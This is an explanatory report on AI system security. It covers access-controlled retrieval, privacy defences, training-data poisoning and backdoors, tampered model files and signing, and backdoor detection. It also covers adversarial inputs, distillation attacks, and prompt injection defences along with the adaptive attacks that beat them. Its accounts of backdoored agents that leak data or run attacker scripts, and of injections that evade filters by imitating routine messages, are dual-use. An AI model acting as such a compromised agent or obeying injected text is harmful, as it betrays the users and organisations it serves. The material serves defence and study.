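A search engine for documents ranks them by how well they match the question, and the ranking takes no account of who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, put the remedy as a formula. For a user u and a question q, the system should return a document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and P is the organisation's access policy.

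A test of the permission check used 300 invented documents from finance, engineering and legal departments, and 300 questions in which users asked about another department's material. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the questions retrieved at least one passage the user wasn't allowed to see, compared with none when the check was on. The check also stopped all 90 prompt injection attempts, 62% to 80% of which had succeeded without it. The retrieval software applies the check before any passages reach the model, so instructions in a prompt can't override it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took seconds to answer.

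*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for assistants that remember past conversations. With unrestricted retrieval, 82% of 100,000 contexts (the text the model receives) contained forbidden items. When the system checked permissions before ranking, none did, and it still found the material users were entitled to see.

Many systems search everything first and then remove forbidden passages. This worked equally well in the memory experiment, because there were too few forbidden items to crowd out the permitted ones, but it works badly in a large shared store. When Arceo and Narsing filtered after the search, the share of relevant passages that reached the user fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000, because other departments' passages filled the list of candidates before the filter removed them.

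Late filtering can also leak data indirectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attackers who send many queries and infer hidden data from the filtered results. This is possible when hidden records affect the results that remain. For example, a search engine may rank documents by how rare a word is across the whole collection, including documents the user can't see.

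The risk of a leak also depends on which software applies the filter. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated the kinds of bugs that occur when application code does the filtering, and two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked. None leaked when the database enforced the rule on each row. At a rate of 0.2%, a company that handles 50,000 questions a day would have 100 leaks a day.

Using a language model to decide who can access data is even less reliable. The system in *ARBITER* (2025) made the right decision 85% of the time, which is not accurate enough to protect sensitive data such as salary files.

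A permission check protects data only if the permissions are correct. If someone has shared a folder of hardship cases with the whole company, the system will show those cases to any employee who asks, even if the check works perfectly. The check also doesn't examine what a permitted document contains, so it won't catch instructions that an attacker has planted in a document everyone may read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this problem as a reason to supervise the model's answers too.

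Several teams have measured large effects from permission checks, and how the checks work explains why. This evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but those standards are low. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, of which 108 reported an improvement. Teams almost always tested their own defences, and only 11 studies let the attacker send several queries and adapt to the replies.

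### Holding less data

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. The main argument for it is that a model can't reveal an illness that was never in its training data. The broadband company could train its assistant on the steps for setting up a payment plan and leave out who asked for one and why.

Removing names from records that the company does need is harder. Liu and colleagues cite a method that replaced identifying details as the system ran, but still had leakage rates of 0.17 on a set of medical conversations and 0.33 on a set of company emails. Anonymisation can also reduce the share of relevant documents that a search finds by up to 35%, because people often search for names and places.

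Deduplication removes repeated passages from training data. The evidence that this protects privacy is partly indirect. Memorisation increases with repetition, and Hayes and colleagues found that vulnerability to membership inference does too, so removing copies should reduce the risk. But deduplication software looks for repeated wording. If fifty differently worded letters each mention the same woman's debt, the software won't treat them as duplicates, and the fact will remain in the training data fifty times.

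The case for retention limits also rests on reasoning, some of it simple arithmetic. If a service receives chats at a steady rate, deleting them after 30 days instead of a year leaves about 92% fewer in storage at any moment, so an intruder who copies the whole store gets that many fewer. An intruder who stays for a year and copies each chat as it arrives still gets the full year's chats.

Deleting data also does not always remove it. Liu and colleagues describe vector stores that mark an embedding as deleted but keep it until someone rebuilds the index, so an attacker with access to the store can still reconstruct some of the text. Deleting a record from the training set does not change a model already trained on it, so the company has to retrain the model or at least stop using it.

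### Output filters

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks or blacks out anything that looks confidential. Filters are good at finding text with a recognisable form, such as a card number, but much worse at finding the same information when it is worded differently.

Liu and colleagues tested models on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Without protection, the models copied long stretches of the source text in 64% to 89% of cases where the rules forbade quotation. A filter that blacked out any run of eight matching terms reduced this to zero. The researchers then let an attacker ask three questions, each of which could build on earlier replies. Even with the filter in place, the attacker recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model and 31.7% from another.

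A security team that counted only passages copied word for word would have recorded a complete success, but a paraphrase can also reveal private information. Saying that the woman "is behind on her bills because of an illness" harms her as much as quoting her file.

Attackers can also keep each reply so short that it contains too little text for the filter to recognise, which Ahmed and colleagues found important when they extracted books. A filter that screens questions blocked extraction attempts in English but let 7.5% of them succeed in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili, according to Liu and colleagues. Bhatt and colleagues point out that filters also can't detect whether an answer draws on training documents that the employee asking isn't allowed to read.

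### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, so an attacker can learn little about that record from the model.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

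No result is much more likely with the record than without it. ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely it can be, and smaller values give stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose δ is 0, and an attacker who studies the model starts out thinking it equally likely that the woman's record is or isn't in the data. Whatever the attacker finds is at most e^ε times as likely if her record is there as if it isn't, so the odds can rise from 1:1 to no more than e^ε:1, which is a probability of e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the attacker can be at most 73% certain that she is in the data. The limit is 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. Real attacks may fall well short of these limits, but at ε = 8 the mathematical guarantee gives her almost no protection.

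The usual way to train a language model with differential privacy is to modify each training step. The software calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the sum of the capped changes. The cap limits the effect of any one example, and the noise hides the effect that remains. The noise also hides some of what the model is supposed to learn.

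Google's VaultGemma gives an idea of how much differential privacy reduces a model's performance. The model has 1 billion weights and was trained from the start with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with the much older GPT-2. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
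|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method than VaultGemma, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between them. The drop is steepest on factual questions, perhaps because many facts appear only a few times in the training data and private training is designed to weaken the influence of rare examples.

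Testing also showed the privacy benefit. The team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Some documents appeared in its training data more than once, up to seven times. Two copies of a sequence double the effective ε to 4, which raises the limit on an attacker's certainty from 88% to 98%. Someone whose details appear in dozens of different documents has even weaker protection.

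Companies have a related problem when they use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which takes less computation than training a whole model this way. It protects the fine-tuning data but not what the model memorised earlier. Bhatt and colleagues add that business secrets, such as a plan to close an office, tend to be spread over many documents. Hiding their combined influence would take so much noise that the model would be of little use.

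Bhatt and colleagues propose instead that a company fine-tune a model only on documents that every intended user may already read. The broadband company could train one model on hardship cases for the hardship team and another on general guidance for everyone. A company usually has to choose between training a model on more documents and letting more people use it. Microsoft sells a version of this approach in its Copilot Tuning product. If the recorded permissions are right, the model can't reveal a fine-tuning document to an intended user who isn't allowed to read it. Bhatt and colleagues support this with a proof but don't measure how useful the resulting models are. The approach addresses security but not privacy, so a member of the hardship team could still use the model to look up a neighbour.

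## Model security and integrity: poisoned training and tampered model files

A model has integrity if it is the one the company meant to use and nobody has secretly changed what it learned. A model that gets a third of customers' questions wrong can still have integrity if that is how its developer released it. High accuracy doesn't prove integrity either, because a backdoored model can answer nearly all questions correctly and still behave as an attacker intended when an input contains the trigger.

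Suppose the broadband company downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and fine-tunes it on old support cases. An attacker may have planted text on web pages that the original developer used for training, slipped false examples into the support cases, or put an altered copy of the model on a download site. Checking the downloaded file against the developer's original would detect only the altered copy.

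### How planted data becomes a backdoor

If a few hundred training texts pair an unusual phrase with a particular response, their small changes to the weights add up, and the phrase comes to trigger the response. Clean texts rarely contain the phrase, so the rest of training may do little to weaken the link.

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text from the public web. An attacker can try to poison this stage just by publishing text online. Developers then post-train the model on smaller, usually private datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Poisoning these datasets requires inside access, perhaps through a contractor who writes examples.

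Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor that makes them send out users' data. They scored less than 1% below the original models on a standard conversation test. Triggers of two or three words worked more than 96% of the time, while at most about 0.3% of ordinary questions set off the backdoor. A tester who asked 1,000 ordinary questions would see about three strange responses at most, and might take them for normal errors.

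### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, and the team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

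Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

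The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Under the old 0.1% assumption, an attacker would have needed about 600 times as much text to poison the largest model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

Writing gibberish is much less harmful than leaking customer records. The team tested a more harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, by teaching Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples for Llama increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

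The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In its account of the study, Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

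### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a model's training data. The page has to have a comment section (3.4% of pages), the software that extracts text from the page has to keep the comment (71.9%), and the page has to pass the developer's filters (5.5%):

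0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of these would have a comment section, and posting that many comments is easy to automate. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, where spam defences might have blocked some. They also used the filters from only one public dataset, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

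Poisoned training data can have little effect on the finished model. In the same study, the team planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in 0.1% of the training tokens. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, this added 19 percentage points to the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's choice. After post-training on clean data, the increase fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept more of the effect, 7.4 of 18.6 points.

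In experiments on agents, larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that carry out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. The models learned from poisoned documents to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". An attacker could choose such a trigger because it occurs naturally on one company's computers, so nobody has to plant it there.

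When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. The backdoor in the largest agent persisted through three stages of clean post-training. On a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command and did about as well as agents trained without poison.

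Graf and colleagues measured a general preference for a company, while Hu and colleagues measured a specific command tied to a trigger. This difference might explain why model size had opposite effects after post-training in the two studies, but neither team tested the other's kind of poison. Today's leading models are also far larger than those either team tested.

The agent backdoor needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries per prompt. That result comes from a single run with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, which was much less effective even at the full 0.1%. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model write gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that so few can give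 an attacker reliable control of an agent. Even a 1.4% rate might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success among thousands of users.

### Model files that run code

An attacker can also harm a company through a model file without changing what the model learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malicious code that is hidden in a model file and can run as soon as someone loads the model.

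Many model files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program, so an engineer who opens the file to try the model may give an intruder access to the computer before using the model. A compromised software package, which is an infrastructure problem, can do the same kind of damage.

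Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous instructions. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), the scanner relies on lists of allowed and forbidden patterns, and such lists are never complete.

Safer formats avoid the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, contains only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a more secure way to load models that exist only as pickle files. A company can also convert such files to a safer format on an isolated computer.

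A safer file format such as safetensors doesn't protect against poisoning, because backdoored weights are ordinary numbers and can be stored in it. Some models also need separate scripts to run, and those scripts can contain malicious code whatever format the weights are in.

### How model signing works

Signing lets a company check that a model file comes from its stated developer and that nobody has changed it since. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes the process in Sigstore, a widely used software signing system. Applied to a model, the process has four steps.

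1. **Hash.** The developer's software calculates a hash of each file, which is a short number that depends on the file's entire contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same one.
2. **Sign.** The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. Sigstore checks the login and issues a one-time certificate that links the signature to that account. The developer uses it to sign the hashes and has no permanent signing key for a thief to steal.
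3. **Publish.** The developer releases the model with its signature. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The developer can search this log for signatures that someone else has made in its name.
4. **Verify.** The company that downloads the model calculates the hashes again and compares them with the signed ones. It also checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the developer it expected.

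If all the checks succeed, the company knows who signed the files and that they have not changed since, but not whether the model was poisoned during training. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages and signs the backdoored weights, the signature will still be valid.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign the weights but not the templates, the files that specify how software formats text for the model. Signing everything in the release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but few public model sites work this way.

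Compression causes another gap, the subject of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. This changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches. A company that quantizes the model itself can sign the result, but if it downloads a version quantized by a third party, it can't use the developer's signature to check the file.

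NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Each signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the companies running the models still have to set up signature checking themselves. Red Hat sells a tool that can check a signature before a model server starts, but only on servers that an administrator has labelled for checking.

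### Provenance records and approved models

A provenance record describes how a file was made. Under SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, it includes who or what built the file, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything that went into it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For the broadband company's model, the record could list the base model, the version of the support cases and the fine-tuning settings. If the company later finds false examples among the cases, it can check its records to see which models it trained on them.

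An AI bill of materials is a simpler record that lists a system's components, such as its models and datasets. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list doesn't show how a change came about or whether a person reviewed it. Neither a bill of materials nor a provenance record can reveal poison that nobody has noticed. For example, a provenance record may correctly name a web dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents.

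Companies can combine these checks in a registry of approved models. For each model, the registry stores the hash, source, provenance record, test results and approver's name. The software that starts models then rejects any file whose hash is not in the registry. This stops engineers from deploying models straight from a public site and intruders from quietly replacing approved files.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a Sigstore signature shows who signed a file but not which site supplied it. An internal registry makes up for this by giving engineers a single approved place to get models. However, it protects a model only after approval, so a model that already had a backdoor keeps it.

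### Screening training data

Developers already filter web text heavily before training, but mostly to remove spam, duplicates and bad writing. These filters accept or reject whole pages, so a poisoned comment under a good article can get through with it. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with the original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%).

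Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that looked like gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the malicious rule in ordinary prose produced a much stronger backdoor than imitation conversations that acted it out (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest agent). The prose documents are also harder for filters to spot.

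Screening is even harder because an attacker needs so few documents. If 250 are enough for a simple backdoor and an attacker gets 2,500 past the other defences, a filter has to catch more than 90% of them, or more than 99% if the attacker gets 25,000 past.

Developers can make it harder to plant text by removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing old and new copies of a page to find recent additions. Graf and colleagues proposed these measures but did not test them. Fine-tuning data is easier to protect because the broadband company can limit who may edit its support cases and have someone read a sample of new ones.

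### Looking for backdoors in finished models

A company that downloads a model can't screen the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they report that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, which often makes the model reproduce training examples. It then looks for phrases that recur in the output and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or a clean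 copy of the model, but it needs access to the weights.

Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the version it started from. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviews a one-page summary of how the weights changed. The backdoors tested replaced the web address in an answer with another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a statistical measure of the change instead.

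| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| The same scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported separately |
| Language model reading a summary (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*) | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Statistical measure (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*), after correction | All in the test | 0 of 6 |

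The perfect scores on clean models are limited evidence that the scanners avoid false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. The statistical measure originally flagged two of its six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate, and the researchers had to correct for this.

When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose one in every 1,000 models a company checks has a backdoor, and its detector finds 85% of them and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean models. It will raise about 26 false alarms for each real backdoor it finds. The company then has to investigate every alarm or reject many clean models.

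The tests also used fairly easy backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly studied fixed trigger phrases, and they warn that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. A trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger, so a method that relies on such leaks would have had little evidence to use. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

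The language-model reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models when it was told in its instructions that the change of web address was intended. An attacker who can write the description of an update could therefore get a backdoor past the reviewer.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme on backdoors for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) concluded that backdoors in large language models remain an unsolved problem, partly because these models accept so many possible inputs. It also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so a detector may flag a flaw that nobody planted. The programme's researchers could not reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model or leaving part of the backdoor behind. A company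 that finds a backdoor is usually better off going back to a clean earlier version of the model, if it has kept one.

### Tampering in practice and in the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious model files on public sites. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a 2024 news report of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, and another from 2025 about models that used broken pickle files to avoid detection. Nobody can estimate a company's chance of downloading a malicious model from these counts without knowing how many models the researchers checked and how many malicious ones they missed.

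The evidence for poisoned weights comes mainly from models that researchers poisoned themselves. Souly et al. and Hu et al. trained their own, and Graf et al. never posted a comment on a real site. Bullwinkel et al. made 45 of the 47 backdoored models they tested and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not how often criminals or governments use them.

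Poisoning may be as common as malicious files even though fewer cases are reported, because it is harder to detect. Malicious code has to do something on the computer that loads it, and a scanner or security team may notice. A backdoor can stay inactive for years, and its effects may look like an ordinary model error. Refusing pickle files and checking signatures is still a sensible start for most companies, because both cost little and address attacks already found in use.

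## Model security and integrity: attacks on a running model

A model with clean training data and a valid signature is still open to attack by anyone who can send it inputs. Attackers may cause a wrong answer with a crafted input, copy the model by collecting its answers, or get it to follow their instructions. These attacks don't change the weights, so checking hashes and scanning for backdoors don't help.

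### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice.

These changes work because they add up. Suppose the broadband company checks photographs of identity cards with a simple model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds the results. It accepts a card if the total is above zero. Each photograph has 10,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A forger's photograph scores −0.5. The forger brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by the same amount, which raises the total by

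10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The photograph now scores 0.5 and passes, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the full range. Real image models are far more complicated, but an attacker with the weights can calculate in much the same way whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers and has to find useful changes by trial and error. Attackers can also work out the changes on a different model and hope the same changes fool the target. If the target is a company's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, attackers can practise on the original.

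Attacking a model by trial and error can take many queries. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that researchers tend to assume attackers can make more queries than they could in practice. The survey didn't include people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the finding may not apply to public chatbots, which let anyone send many messages.

Published defences against adversarial images regularly fail when someone attacks them seriously. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) names one exception, a form of adversarial training in which developers keep generating new attacks while they train the model. It protects only against the kinds of image change the developers generated.

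### Copying a model through its answers

The identity-card model is easy to copy if it outputs its totals. A photograph that is black except for one white pixel reveals that pixel's weight, so 10,000 such photographs reveal all the weights. The company could make this harder by reporting only whether a card passed.

A large language model has far too many weights for an attacker to recover them this way, so attackers copy its behaviour instead. They send it many prompts and train their own model to give similar answers. Developers call this distillation and often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation gives the attacker an imitation of the model, not the exact copy they would get by stealing the file of weights.

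In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive questions |
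| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

Some of the DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces examples for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

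Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and other technical evidence, and that industry partners had seen some of the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The announcement includes no reply from any of them and no measurement of how much the activity improved their models.

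A rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a given time, so it depends on account checks that stop one organisation from opening thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges averaged only about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy customer's software could send in a day. The three companies used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

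Detection software looks for patterns across accounts. One prompt asking for a careful data analysis seems harmless, but tens of thousands of slight variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are suspicious. So are accounts that share payment methods or send synchronized queries. Anthropic has built software to detect these signs and has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most.

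Anthropic gives no figures for how much these measures have reduced copying. The company detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. People who copy a model also keep the answers they collected before their accounts were banned.

### Why prompt injection has no simple repair

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classes both adversarial images and prompt injection as manipulation of a model's input. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases, so security teams sometimes assume that the same fix will work for both.

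The older attack is SQL injection, named after the language software uses to send commands to a database. Suppose a web form asks for a customer's name, and the website pastes the name into a command that looks up the customer's record. An attacker can type text that the database reads as the end of the name and the start of a new command, perhaps one that lists every customer.

Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with a gap where the user's input, such as a name, belongs, and sends the input separately. The database parses the command before it fills the gap, so it treats whatever an attacker typed as data.

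A language model has no such gap. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explained that a model only ever predicts the next token. The operator's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email form one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, from which the model calculates

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

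Any earlier token can affect the result. Developers mark where the instructions end and the email begins, but these marks are also tokens. The model has learned to use them, though nothing guarantees that it will.

A strict barrier would also make the model less useful. To summarise an email, it has to let the email's words affect its answer. Users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a repair manual. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them.

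### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might try to talk the broadband company's chatbot into offering a discount that the company's instructions forbid. This overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model will later read while working for someone else. The text can be in an email, a web page or a shared file, so the attacker doesn't need an account with the company. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, started with an email.

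Tools make indirect injection much more dangerous. David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can, and to ask what the worst result would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 adds that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Marking, filtering and training

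One defence that takes little effort is to mark untrusted text, for example by putting it between labels and telling the model to treat everything inside them as data. According to David C., Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder. Another is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

Input filters check text before the model acts on it. A list of forbidden phrases is a poor filter because attackers can reword an attack to avoid them, so many filters are small models trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. Output filters can check an agent's next action as well as a model's answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an input filter inspects what the agent's tools return and an output filter blocks actions that look dangerous.

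Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may receive safety policies, guidance from a product's developer, requests from a user and text from the internet, and that it should prioritize the most trusted. If an email contains instructions that contradict the user's, a model trained this way should ignore them.

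OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to invent prompt injection attacks and then trained GPT-5.6 to resist them. OpenAI's newest models already did so well on the usual tests that those tests could barely measure further improvement. Its earlier models were still highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's attacks.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or against automated attacks not designed for their defence.

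The team adapted its attacks to each defence. For the automated attacks, a program wrote candidates, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. The table gives results for some of the prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
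|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

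With fixed attacks from a standard test, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. A fixed test overstates protection because developers may have designed or trained their defence with the same or similar attacks, while a real attacker can study the defence and write a new attack. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy required an extra step. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages.

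Real attackers may succeed less often than these figures suggest, because the team gave its automated attacks plenty of computing power and let some of them see a filter's confidence score. The team tested whether the defences could be broken and did not study the resources required. But the human competitors, who had limited information about the systems, did better than the automated search. In a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

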